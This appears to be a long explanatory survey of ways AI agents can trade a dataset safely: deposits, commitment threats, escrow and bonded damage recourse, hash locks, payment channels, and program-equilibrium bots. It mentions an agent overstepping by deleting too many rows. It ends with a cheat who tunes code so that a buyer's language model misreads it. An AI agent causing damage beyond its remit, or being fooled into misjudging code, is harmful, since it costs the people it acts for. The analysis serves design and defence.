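When either agent can destroy the money, each can also blackmail the other. In FileBounty, A could threaten to report B falsely at the first piece unless B pays a ransom. With ten pieces and deposits of 100, the false report would cost B its deposit and 90 of the price, so B might seem better off paying any ransom up to 190.

Janin and colleagues argue that B should refuse. If B pays, A can make the same threat at the next piece. Carrying out the threat would also cost A its deposit, so a rational A won't do it. If A knows that B understands this, A has no reason to make the threat.

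But the argument assumes that A can change its mind. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies agents that can bind themselves with programs that nobody can stop. In one example, one player has a coin and the other can destroy them both. Normally the first player keeps the coin, because the second has no reason to carry out a threat to destroy them. But if the second player has already published a program that will destroy them both unless the first player hands over the coin, the first player hands it over.

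Such a program could exploit the simple design in which a refusal destroys everything. Once B has delivered good data, B loses 150 if A refuses, so A could demand a ransom of almost that much. A would then have both the data and a profit. If the deposits were 500 each, the ransom could be almost 600. A larger deposit from B therefore increases both the penalty for cheating and the amount A can extort.

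B can protect itself by publishing a program that never pays ransoms, which makes threatening B pointless. This works only if B commits before A does. Landis and Schwartzbach find that the first agent to commit generally has the advantage.

They also analyse two escrow contracts with the same purpose. In one, the seller can publish a program that forces the buyer to dispute a delivery it received, so the buyer loses its deposit. The other contract is immune to this attack. A proof that honesty is the best strategy can therefore fail once the agents can make binding threats. Checking for such attacks is intractable in general, but there is a fast method for two agents that can see each other's moves. Designers of a simple two-party deposit contract could run this check before anyone puts money into it.

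### Where the forfeited money goes

A contract can destroy a forfeited deposit or pay it to the victim. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's contract destroys whatever is left after ledger fees, so a buyer with a valid complaint gets back only its own money. A would then gain nothing, instead of the 50 it would have gained from an honest deal. If A also received B's deposit of 50, it would be exactly as well off as if B had delivered.

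A larger payout would make A better off if the deal failed. A might then write an order that B is likely to misunderstand, or set a deadline that B will probably miss. Friedman describes this temptation in cases where one party holds the other's cash.

A payout also encourages false complaints when the check is unreliable. Suppose B delivers good data, a false complaint succeeds one time in ten, and A loses its deposit of 50 if the complaint fails. A risks an expected loss of 45 by complaining. If B's deposit is 500, the expected gain is:

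- 10 if the contract refunds the price and destroys B's deposit, so A has no reason to lie.
- 60 if the contract also pays B's deposit to A, so lying is profitable.

To deter A in the second case, its own deposit would have to rise to at least 67. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) derives the deposits for a sale in which the evidence of cheating can be wrong. With an error rate of *ε*, the buyer has to deposit

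2(1 − *ε*) / (1 − 2*ε*) × the price.

For a price of 100, this is 225 if the evidence is wrong 10 per cent of the time and 600 if it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, no deposit is large enough. The same limit applies to an appointed arbiter, according to *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020).

Destroying the money also has drawbacks, because some deals fail without anyone cheating. Raub finds that if this risk is high, the party that moves first won't take part without some compensation. In the laboratory experiments he reviews, compensation strongly affected trust and cooperation. A sensible compromise for the dataset might be to pay A up to 50 from B's deposit and destroy the rest. A would then have no reason to prefer a breach, and B could still have much more than 50 at stake.

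### Deposits for damage

An agent can also cause damage while doing what its customer allowed it to do. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system called Recourse for cases such as an agent deleting too many rows from a customer's database. The company that runs the agent, or someone backing it, locks up a bond to pay for such damage.

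A contract specifies, before the agent acts, what the agent may change, how to undo a mistake, which evidence counts and how to calculate compensation. If something goes wrong, the software first tries to restore the data from a backup. Signed receipts record what the agent did and how much the restoration recovered. The customer can then claim for the remaining loss, up to a maximum.

Anyone who files or disputes a claim must put up a smaller bond. If nobody disputes the claim within a set period, the contract pays it. If someone disputes it, or the evidence is incomplete, the claim goes to an arbitrator.

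Recourse excludes data leaks, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, because nobody can reliably limit or measure those losses in advance. It could handle part of the dataset deal. For example, the contract might pay A a fixed amount for each missing row, since a program can count missing rows. A complaint that the data is useless would still need an arbitrator.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse mainly on simulated database work with deliberately introduced faults. It reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8 per cent (±12.6 percentage points) compared with a system that only checked permissions and restored data. In one comparison, the harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of this reduction, slightly less than half, and the other 1,332 came from differences in which actions the two systems allowed.

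An escrow service run by one company produced identical results with the same payout rule. The ledger's advantage is that the company running the agent can't refuse to pay once the contract has settled a claim.

Someone also has to look for false claims when payouts are automatic. If each side posts a bond of 100 and inspecting a claim costs 10, a watcher makes money on average only by challenging claims that are at least 55 per cent likely to be false. In a simulation with inflated claims and no challengers, losses rose from 3,782 units to 18,853. When colluding challengers had even odds of capturing a dispute, the system wrongly rejected 58 per cent of claims.

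A payout without an arbitrator also needs reliable evidence, which can be either a receipt signed by the provider of the database or other service, or evidence that anyone can check from public data. Receipts signed only by the operator's own software aren't enough. In the tests with a real database program, a code repository and a simulated cloud service, the operator controlled everything, so all the receipts were of this kind. Bindschaedler and colleagues have not yet tested automatic payouts with independent evidence from real providers.

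They also measured how large the bond has to be. When failures happened one at a time, a bond equal to the maximum payout was enough, and a larger one didn't reduce losses any further. When several happened at once, a bond of ten times the maximum covered eight failures but not sixteen. As the bond grew across the range of sizes they tested, the share of it in use fell from 67 per cent to 3 per cent.

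The ledger fee for an undisputed claim could range from less than a cent, at the rate measured on a test network, to $278, at the highest rate considered. A $278 fee would take more than a quarter of a $1,000 payout and make a claim over a $100 dataset pointless.

### What deposits cost

With FileBounty's deposits, A and B lock up 300 between them to make a joint gain of 90. At 10 per cent a year, the interest on 300 is about 2.50 for a month and almost nothing for an hour. The limit on simultaneous deals is a bigger constraint. If B has 1,000 and must deposit 100 for each sale, it can serve only ten buyers at once, and each dispute can tie up a deposit for a day or more.

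If each slice is useful and has its own hash, the agents could split the purchase into ten separate sales of 10, which would reduce B's deposit to 10 at a time. But they would pay ledger fees ten times. At 2020 prices, the three transactions in a single FileBounty sale could cost almost as much as the average x402 payment.

Deposits also exclude honest agents whose owners have little money. In Raub's model, posting a hostage can signal that someone is reliable, but only if it costs reliable people less than unreliable ones. A cash deposit is easiest for an agent with a rich owner, so it may be a better sign of wealth than of honesty. A backer could post the deposit for a poorer agent, but the two agents would then depend on a third party, and the backer would first want to know whether the poorer agent is trustworthy.

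A deposit deters cheating only if whoever controls the agent cares about losing it. A can see on the ledger that B has locked up 50, but not whose money it is. B's owner may have stolen it, or borrowed it without intending to repay.

Even an honest owner may respond too slowly when an agent loses deposits. The owner loses the money when the language model makes a mistake, so the owner has to notice the losses and change how the agent behaves. An owner with thousands of agents might not notice until one of them has forfeited many deposits. In such cases, A is better off if the contract pays B's deposit to A instead of destroying it, since the money covers some of A's loss even when the risk of losing the deposit didn't change B's behaviour.

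## Hash locks and channels opened in advance

A hash lock lets the recipient collect a payment only by publishing a secret. This removes one opportunity to cheat, whereas a deposit penalizes an agent after it cheats. Hash locks work on any ledger that can compute a hash and check the time.

### A payment that only a secret can open

Suppose B has a secret that A wants to buy for 100.

1. B computes the hash of the secret and sends the hash to A. The secret has to be long and random, or A could find it by hashing guesses.
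2. A locks 100 in a smart contract with two rules. Before a deadline, B can collect the money by submitting a value with that hash. After the deadline, A can take the money back.
3. B submits the secret. The contract hashes it, finds a match and pays B.
4. A reads the secret on the ledger, where everyone can see it.

If B never submits the secret, A gets its 100 back. Neither agent has a decisive message to withhold, because B has to send the secret to the ledger to get paid. The agents now depend on the ledger accepting B's message before the deadline, and most attacks on hash locks exploit it.

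### Swapping coins on two ledgers

The same lock can connect two ledgers whose programs can't read each other. Herlihy (2018), in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*, measures the deadlines in units of Δ, the time one party needs to publish or change a contract and the other needs to notice. If A and B want to swap coins, Herlihy's rule gives this schedule:

1. A picks a secret and locks its coins for B on ledger 1, with a deadline of 4Δ.
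2. B sees A's contract and locks its own coins for A on ledger 2, using the same hash and a deadline of 3Δ.
3. A submits the secret on ledger 2 and collects B's coins.
4. B reads the secret there, submits it on ledger 1 and collects A's coins.

A has to lock first because it knows the secret. If B went first, A could take B's coins without having locked anything. The deadlines differ to give B time for the last step. If both were 3Δ, A could collect at the last moment and then take its own coins back before B could react.

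| Who stops | What happens |
|---|---|
| B, before locking its coins | A gets its coins back after 4Δ |
| A, after both have locked | B gets its coins back after 3Δ and A after 4Δ |
| B, after A has collected | A has B's coins and can recover its own |

Herlihy accepts the last outcome because only the party that stopped is worse off. But B may have stopped because its server crashed, and a crash has the same result on the ledger as any other failure to act.

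Longer swaps work the same way. In Herlihy's example, Alice pays Bob in one currency, Bob pays Carol in another, and Carol gives Alice the title to a Cadillac, with deadlines of 6Δ, 5Δ and 4Δ. Herlihy proves that such a swap is possible only if a chain of transfers leads from each participant to every other. If some participants only receive, the others do better by leaving them out. The proof also assumes that every transfer takes place on a ledger, and a large dataset usually can't be put on one.

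### Selling the key to a file

The dataset is too big for the ledger, but a decryption key is short enough to publish there. B can encrypt the dataset, send it to A privately and use the key as the secret in a hash lock. A locks 100, and B collects it by publishing the key.

This guarantees that A gets the key with the right hash, but not that the key decrypts anything useful. B could encrypt random numbers and still get paid. The two well-known solutions both require the agents to agree on a test that a program can run, such as comparing the file's hash with a known one, or counting the rows and looking for empty columns.

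In a zero-knowledge contingent payment, before A locks any money, B proves that the encrypted file will pass the agreed test when decrypted with the key that matches the published hash. The proof reveals neither the key nor the file. A checks it on its own computer, and the ledger handles only an ordinary hash lock. The drawback is that B needs computing power to produce the proof, which must cover both the encryption and the test. Some proof systems also need a one-time setup, and whoever carries it out dishonestly may be able to cheat.

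Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust (2018), in *FairSwap*, replace the proof with a complaint that a contract can check:

1. B runs the test and records every intermediate result. It encrypts the pieces of the file and these results separately, and sends them all to A.
2. B publishes one hash that commits it to everything it sent, and another that commits it to the key.
3. A checks that what it received matches the first hash, then locks 100.
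4. B publishes the key. A decrypts the file and repeats the test.
5. If the file fails, A looks for a step whose recorded result is wrong. It sends the contract only the encrypted inputs and output of that step, with hashes showing that they belong to what B committed to.
6. The contract decrypts these few items, repeats the step and refunds A if the result is wrong. If A doesn't complain in time, B gets the money.

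If the file fails the test but B's records show it passing, the recorded result of at least one step must be false. A complaint stays small even for a big file. The contract needs ten hashes to confirm that an item belongs to a set of 1,024 encrypted items, and about twenty for a set of a million.

FairSwap also fixes a weakness in Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's deposit contract, which couldn't distinguish gibberish sent by B from gibberish made up by A. In FairSwap, B commits to the exact encrypted file before A locks any money.

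| | Zero-knowledge contingent payment | FairSwap |
|---|---|---|
| Who shows what | B proves that the file passes | A proves that the file fails |
| When | Before A locks money | After B publishes the key |
| Expensive part | Making B's proof | A dispute on the ledger |
| When B gets paid | On publishing the key | When A confirms or the complaint period ends |
| What A must not miss | Nothing, since the key stays on the ledger | The complaint period |

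FairSwap suits large files and buyers that stay online, while a proof suits small files with a simple test. *OptiSwap* (Eckey, Faust and Schlosser, 2019) further reduces the cost of a FairSwap-style sale when nobody complains. In either design, anyone with a copy of the encrypted file can read it once the key is public, so B has to send the file over a private connection.

Neither design can detect invented numbers in a correctly formatted table. *Fair and Decentralized Exchange of Digital Goods* (Futoransky, Sarraute and colleagues, 2020) adds a notary who vouches that the data is authentic. This covers facts that no program can establish from the file alone, but A and B then have to agree on a notary they both trust.

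### Price changes, spite and bribes

In the two-ledger swap, A can check the market before revealing its secret. If B's coins have lost value, A can let the deadline pass and keep its own. A therefore has a free option to buy B's coins at a fixed price.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya, 2020) models how often such swaps would fail. In its standard case, one of B's coins is worth two of A's, its price has a volatility of 10 per cent an hour, and transactions take hours to confirm. Each side values a completed swap 30 per cent above the market value of the coins it gets. If they agree on a price of 2, and we ignore interest and price trends, A completes the swap only if B's coin is still worth more than 2/1.3, or about 1.54, of A's coins.

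B can also walk away, which earlier work had neglected. After A locks its coins, B won't lock its own if their price has risen too far, because it would rather keep them. B also withdraws if the price has fallen too far, because it expects A to quit. In the standard case, A would start a swap only at an agreed price between 1.5 and 2.5. Higher volatility lowers the best success rate the agents can achieve.

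Deposits raise the success rate, but Xu and colleagues had to assume a service that watches both ledgers and decides who quit, and they knew of no such service. Community members at Bisq, a trading platform that uses deposits and human arbitrators, told them that 3 to 5 per cent of trades fail and go to arbitration, and that the share rises when prices are volatile.

Faster ledgers help a lot. At a volatility of 10 per cent an hour, the price typically moves about 20 per cent in four hours, but only 0.5 per cent in ten seconds. In the dataset deal, B has the option because B has the key. If another buyer offers more for exclusive access before A's deadline, B can keep the key and sell to that buyer. A should therefore set the shortest deadline that B can reliably meet.

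An agent can also lock up a counterparty's money out of spite, which is called griefing. *4-Swap* (2025) describes two ways to do this in a two-ledger swap. B can disappear after A locks its coins, which costs B nothing. Or A can withhold the secret after both have locked their coins, which freezes A's own coins too. A dataset seller can also grief at no cost by publishing a hash, waiting for A to lock 100 and never responding, and it can do this to many buyers at once.

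Bribery is more serious, because the victim can lose everything it put in. Suppose A tries to collect B's coins on ledger 2. A's transaction contains the secret, and on many ledgers anyone can read a transaction while it waits in the queue. B can read the secret there, use it to collect A's coins on ledger 1, and bribe the operators of ledger 2 to ignore A's transaction until the deadline. B then takes back its own coins. *4-Swap* proposes a four-transaction protocol designed to prevent both griefing and bribery.

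In the dataset deal, A could use the same trick to read the key and still get its refund, and it would profit as long as the bribe was below 100. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the queue isn't public on the main ledgers x402 uses. A central operator orders the transactions there, so B has to trust that operator instead.

### Opening a channel

A hash-locked sale needs at least two ledger transactions, one to lock the money and one to collect it. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, measures the costs of a design in which a contract pays only after checking a proof. When the contract checks many proofs together, locking the money costs more than checking the proof, so the post concludes that funding many payments at once would save more than combining proofs.

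A channel does this. Two agents put money on the ledger once and then pay each other by exchanging signed messages. The best-known example is the Lightning Network, which runs on Bitcoin. If A wants to buy slices of the dataset for 10 each, a Lightning-style channel works as follows:

1. **Funding.** A prepares to put 100 into a joint account that pays out only with both signatures. Before A sends the money, B signs a closing transaction that would return all of it to A. Otherwise B could hold the 100 hostage by refusing to sign later.
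2. **Updates.** After the first slice, both sign a new closing transaction that gives A 90 and B 10. They don't publish it. After seven slices, the latest one gives A 30 and B 70.
3. **Revocation.** At each update, each agent gives the other a secret that cancels the previous balance. If an agent publishes a cancelled balance anyway, the other can use the secret to take all the money in the channel, provided it acts within a set period.
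4. **Closing.** The agents sign a final balance together, or one of them publishes the latest balance and waits for the period to end.

The penalty depends on how much the cheat has left in the channel. After seven slices, A could publish the opening balance and take back all 100. It gains 70 if B doesn't notice and loses its remaining 30 if B does, so cheating pays on average unless B notices at least 70 per cent of the time. If A has only 1 left, B has to notice 99 per cent of the time. If A has nothing left, it risks nothing by trying. Lightning therefore makes each side keep a reserve in the channel, although a small reserve is a weak deterrent by itself.

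An agent such as B that runs only when its owner needs it may be offline during the period for objecting. B can hire a watcher, often called a watchtower, to check the ledger for cancelled balances. B gives the watcher a prepared transaction that sends the penalty to B. The watcher can't redirect the money, but it can fail to act or take a bribe from A to do nothing. B can reduce this risk by hiring several watchers, since only one has to respond.

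### Payments that pass through other channels

A and B can pay each other without a shared channel if both have one with C. For A to pay B 10, B picks a secret and sends A its hash. A promises to pay C 10 if C reveals the secret before two o'clock, and C promises to pay B 10 if B reveals it before one o'clock. B reveals the secret to C and gets paid, and C then uses it to collect from A. The deadlines differ for the same reason as in a two-ledger swap. C can't steal the money, but A and B need a route on which every channel has enough money for the payment.

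Long routes make griefing more effective. *Griefing-Penalty* (2020) explains that a recipient that never reveals the secret freezes money in every channel along the route until the deadlines pass, and loses nothing itself. A payment of 100 through five channels would tie up 500 in total.

Honest agents can lose money when the ledger is too congested to process their claims before the deadlines. *Flood & Loot* (2020) describes an attack in which the attacker controls a sender and a recipient and routes as many small payments as possible through its victims. The recipient reveals the secrets and collects from the victims. The sender then refuses to pay them, so all the victims have to claim their money on the ledger before the deadline. The ledger can't process all the claims in time, and the attacker takes back the payments whose deadlines have passed.

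Lightning's specifications suggest that an agent send its claim to the ledger seven blocks before a payment expires, or about 70 minutes on Bitcoin. Most of the network ran the same software when the paper *Flood & Loot* appeared, so most victims would have sent their claims at the same block and made the congestion worse.

Congestion also weakens the penalty for publishing an old balance, according to *Mass Exit Attacks on the Lightning Network* (2022), because the victim again has to react in time. *A Survey of Layer-Two Blockchain Protocols* (2022) describes another attack, in which the attacker cuts the victim off from the rest of the network and passes on new blocks slowly, so that deadlines expire before the victim expects them to. A watcher with a separate connection would help against this attack, but it couldn't relieve congestion.

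### Channels for other agreements

A state channel extends this idea from balances to any agreement that a program can carry out. A and B put money into a contract that contains the rules. At each step, they both sign the current state of the agreement, which includes a number that goes up by one each time. For a dataset subscription, the state might also include the slices delivered, the amount owed and the price for next week.

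If both cooperate, the ledger records only the opening and the final split of the money. If A stops signing, B submits the latest state that both signed. The contract waits for a set period in case A has a newer one, then applies the rules starting from the newest state submitted. For instance, a rule could let B collect what A owes if A hasn't signed a new state within a day. Some designs don't penalize an agent for submitting an old state and just replace it with the newer one, but the honest agent still has to submit the newer one before the waiting period ends.

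A state channel can handle many steps cheaply, but the contract can't verify whether B sent a slice that A refuses to sign for. The agents could include FairSwap's complaint procedure in the channel's rules, so that B can collect by publishing a key and the contract checks the file only if A objects. They would have to do this before a dispute starts, because adding a rule later requires both agents' signatures.

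### What x402 and MPP use

In the basic version of x402, a facilitator submits each signed payment to the ledger, without hash locks or channels. Ling and colleagues found that the signature covers the payee and the amount but not the item, so a buyer may be able to sign for one item and claim another at the same price.

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, ran more than 25,000 test requests and tried some of their attacks on live services. When a server delivered before the payment was final, up to 5.18 per cent of deliveries went unpaid, even with an honest facilitator. One live service that didn't check for reused payments delivered 248 times for a single payment. In one variant of the attacks, an outsider can submit the buyer's payment before the facilitator does, and the server then refuses service although the buyer has paid.

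Servers can prevent most of this by waiting until a payment is final and recording which payments they have accepted. But these measures mainly protect the seller. If B takes A's 100 and sends a worthless file, the basic protocol cannot return the money.

x402 added channels in May 2026, as announced in *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (d'Argent, Roscoe et al., 2026). These are simpler than Lightning channels because money moves in only one direction. A deposits money once and then signs a voucher with each request. Each voucher shows the total A has agreed to pay so far, which is 70 after seven slices. B can check the signature without consulting the ledger and later submits only the latest voucher. There is no need to penalize B for submitting an old voucher, because B would only receive less money.

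The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which the payments company Stripe and the ledger company Tempo launched in March 2026, has similar channels called sessions. A session takes two ledger transactions whether the buyer signs 10 vouchers or 10,000, according to Tempo's *MPP Sessions*. At the example price of $0.000025 per token of AI-generated text, a $10 deposit pays for 400,000 tokens. Paying for each token separately, without a session, would take 400,000 ledger transactions.

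The main danger for the seller is that the buyer withdraws its deposit before the seller has submitted the latest voucher. Both systems make the buyer wait first:

| | x402 channels | MPP sessions on Tempo |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's wait to withdraw alone | 86,400 seconds (one day) in the documentation's example | 900 seconds (15 minutes) |
| What the seller has to do | Submit vouchers well within the delay | Check for withdrawal requests, ideally every minute |
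| Size of deposit | Five times the price of a request by default, and at least three | Up to a limit that the buyer sets |

A long wait protects a seller whose server fails, but it also freezes the buyer's money for longer if the seller disappears. With Tempo's 15-minute wait, a seller that goes offline for that long can lose everything it has earned but not yet collected. MPP's *Sessions* documentation warns that the ledger doesn't notify sellers of withdrawal requests. Collecting often limits the loss. If B submits its voucher whenever about 10 has built up, it can lose roughly 10 at most. An MPP channel never expires, so a deposit the buyer forgets stays locked until someone closes the channel.

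Vouchers guarantee payment but don't guarantee delivery. If A signs for a slice and B sends junk, A can stop buying and lose only that slice's price. The seller also meters the buyer's use. MPP lets a voucher authorise more than the buyer has used, and the standard server software collects payment only for recorded use. A dishonest seller could change that software, so A should raise the authorised total in small steps.

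Metering can also hurt sellers. A buyer can send an AI service a question that triggers long hidden reasoning but only a short answer. Ling and colleagues prove that no price based only on the visible answer can both be fair to honest users and limit this abuse. They estimate that buyers could exploit the gap by factors of 35 to 3,213 across ten commercial language models.

### When it pays to set up in advance

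A channel suits two agents that expect to trade often. It takes two ledger transactions in total, while direct payments take one each, so it saves transactions from the third payment onwards. Checking a voucher takes microseconds. Each agent also knows the other's key and that the money is there, which it can't know when it sells on credit. False names don't help a buyer much, because each new channel needs its own deposit.

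The deposit also caps what a malfunctioning agent can spend in one channel. This is useful because the spending controls Cloudflare has announced for agents' wallets limit single payments but not sequences of them, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026). But an agent can open another channel when the first one's deposit runs out, so its owner still needs an overall budget.

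A channel offers little to two strangers who want to trade only once. If A buys the whole dataset in one payment, opening and closing a channel only adds a transaction and a delay. A hash-locked sale fits better because it needs no earlier contact and can tie payment to a checked file. The agents could also route the payment through existing channels using Lightning, which MPP lists among its payment methods, but both would already need channels with somebody else.

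Agents can also avoid ledger fees by using a company that combines their payments. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, offers this for x402 through its gateway, but both agents then depend on Circle. Even the basic version of x402 is fairly concentrated. Ling and colleagues found that three facilitators handled 71 per cent of its transactions in mid-May 2026.

Companies continue to adopt these systems. The Linux Foundation now hosts x402, and the payments company Block joined the x402 Foundation in September 2026 (PYMNTS, *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments*, 2026). But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have mostly shown that agents can pay over ledgers, and still need to measure whether this works better than centralised payment. A fair comparison for channels would have to include the money locked in deposits and the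 cost of watching for withdrawals, as well as the low fee per payment.

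## Agents that read each other's programs

Deposits, hash locks and channels control what happens to an agent's money. Agents could also check in advance how a counterparty will decide by reading its program. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs can be transparent to each other in a way people can't, and suggests games between such programs as a natural model for trade between AI agents.

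In these games, each principal submits a program that receives the other principal's code and then chooses an action. In 2004, Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither principal could do better by changing only their own program.

### Keeping the deal with an exact copy

Suppose A decides whether to pay 100 at the same moment that B decides whether to deliver the dataset. With the same gains as before, each does better by cheating (not paying or not delivering), whatever the other does, yet both prefer the outcome where neither cheats to the one where both do. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

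Now suppose both submit the same program, which compares the other program's code with its own. If the two are identical, it pays when acting for the buyer and delivers when acting for the seller. Otherwise it does neither. The two programs match, so the trade goes ahead. If B submitted anything else, A's program wouldn't pay, and B would gain nothing at best, instead of 40. A is in the same position, so neither has a reason to switch, even though they trade only once and have no deposits.

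*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces it to earlier work by Howard and McAfee. Its weakness is that it rejects any program that differs from it, even by a comment in the code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that two such agents refuse to trade if one's program is in C++ and the other's is in Python. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into hostile cliques. A list of approved programs would help, but somebody would have to maintain it, so the agents would depend on a registry.

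Exact matching is less of a problem if the agents can talk first. They can agree on one program text and both submit it, much as two companies sign the same contract.

### Which deals programs can sustain

Tennenholtz also proved that a pair of programs can sustain exactly those results that meet two conditions. Some combination of actions, possibly random, must produce the average gains, and each side must get at least what it could secure however the other acts. In the dataset deal, either agent can secure zero by refusing to trade. To sustain such a result, each program takes its action from that combination if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise does whatever hurts the other agent most.

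Honest trade meets the conditions, but so do many other results. For example, B could always deliver while A pays only 60 per cent of the time. A would gain 90 on average and B would gain nothing. B still couldn't do better with another program, because A's program would then never pay.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) explains that game theorists had already found the same range of results for patient players who meet repeatedly. Programs make that range available in a single deal. The theorem doesn't help A and B choose among the results, and each would like to publish a program that favours itself and leave the other to accept it. Landis and Schwartzbach's finding that the first agent to commit generally has the advantage suggests a race to publish, and if both publish at once and each program rejects the other's terms, they make no deal.

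### Programs that look for a proof

An agent that wants to trade with programs unlike its own has to work out what they will do. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will keep the deal with it. FairBot keeps the deal if it finds a proof and refuses otherwise. No program can cheat FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

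When two FairBots meet, they trade. This outcome is harder to see, because each FairBot keeps the deal only if it finds a proof that the other will. It seems that neither can go first and both will refuse. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It says that if a proof system includes ordinary arithmetic and can prove "if *T* has a proof, then *T* is true" for any statement *T*, it can also prove *T* itself. This is surprising because the premise is stronger than it sounds. For example, a system that could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" could also prove 0 = 1.

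For two FairBots acting for A and B, let *T* be the statement "A pays and B delivers".

1. If there is a proof that B delivers, A's program finds it and pays.
2. If there is a proof that A pays, B's program finds it and delivers.
3. A proof of *T* would give a proof of each half. Both programs would then keep the deal, so *T* would be true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 follow from the code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry out this reasoning. It can therefore prove "if *T* has a proof, then *T* is true".
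5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *T*. Both programs find the proof they need, and the trade goes ahead.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *S* that means "if *S* has a proof, then *T* is true". Suppose *S* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *S* has one. Together, the two proofs give a proof of *T*, and by step 4, *T* is then true. So if *S* has a proof, *T* is true, which is what *S* means. This argument is therefore a proof of *S*, and since *S* has a proof, *T* is true.

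Two FairBots can trade with each other even if they are written in different languages and use somewhat different proof systems. FairBot also pays a seller that would have delivered for nothing. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and describe another program, PrudentBot, which pays only if it can also prove that the other program would refuse to deal with a cheat. PrudentBot trades with itself and with FairBot, but it takes data without paying from a seller whose program always delivers. Such a seller is therefore at risk even from buyers that keep their deals with everyone else.

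A small change to FairBot's rule can reverse the result. Suppose a program keeps the deal unless it can prove that the other will cheat. Two copies of this program cheat each other, even though it looks more generous than FairBot, because the argument from Löb's theorem now leads to cheating. What happens when this trusting program meets FairBot had been an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping the two actions throughout the code turns one program into the other, so they must act in opposite ways. Since no program can cheat FairBot, FairBot must be the one that cheats. If A ran FairBot and B ran the trusting program, A would get the dataset for free.

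### Proofs of limited length

The argument so far allows proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching eventually. Critch limits the number of characters in the proofs each program can consider. If the limit is too low, two FairBots find no proof and refuse to trade. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs, which implies that two FairBots trade whenever the limit is high enough. The result also covers differently written programs, if each keeps the deal when it finds a proof and searches further when the other's code is longer.

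Searching every proof up to such a limit is impractical. Duclaux and colleagues proved, without running the searches, what their programs would do. Some pairs of programs need a proof that a search will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof can always be about as short as the limit on the search.

A more practical arrangement might be for B to send a proof with its program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. AI can already write proofs of this kind. Duclaux and colleagues used agents based on Claude models to write most of their 159,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics in about two months. *Math for AI safety* describes an automated pipeline that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

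### Programs that run each other

A program could also run the other program and copy what it does. If both programs do this, neither finishes, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on. *Robust program equilibrium* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that has a small chance of keeping the deal without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program would treat it, and does the same.

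Suppose both agents use this rule and the chance is 5 per cent. A's program either pays at once or runs B's program, which either delivers at once or runs A's. The chain ends after 20 programs on average. The last program in the chain keeps the deal, and each earlier one copies it, so both agents always keep the deal. Oesterheld compares the rule to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

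This program isn't completely safe from cheats. Against a seller that never delivers, A would pay 5 per cent of the time and lose 5 on average. But the seller would gain only 5, compared with 40 from an honest deal. For these payoffs, B has no reason to cheat as long as A's chance of paying without looking is below 40 per cent. A has no reason to cheat as long as B's chance is below a third.

With more than two agents, each simulation can start several others. For three agents and a small chance of stopping, each starts almost two more on average, so their number can keep growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper et al., 2025) describes programs that avoid this problem if all the agents share a source of random numbers. It also proves that without a shared source, simulation can't sustain every result in Tennenholtz's theorem.

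The rules lead to different results depending on the seller that A meets:

| A's rule | Seller always delivers | Seller never delivers | Seller uses the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade only with an exact copy | A takes the data without paying | No deal | Trade |
| FairBot | Trade | No deal | Trade |
| PrudentBot | A takes the data without paying | No deal | Trade |
| Keep the deal unless B provably cheats | Trade | No deal | No deal |
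| Simulate, with a 5% chance of paying anyway | Trade | A pays for nothing 5% of the time | Trade |

### Experiments with language models

Early attempts to use these ideas on ordinary code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. The three most successful programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models might do better, since they can read a program and judge what it will probably do without proving it.

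*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public library, and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, predicting 88 per cent correctly after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the class names. It still got 84 per cent right when they also replaced the other names in the code with random strings. All the models were less accurate on average for strategies that involve chance.

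Newer models would probably score higher, but the average over a public library may greatly overstate how well a model reads code written to mislead it, which is what A needs to know. A cheat could try hundreds of versions of a program on the model A uses and submit one that the model misreads.

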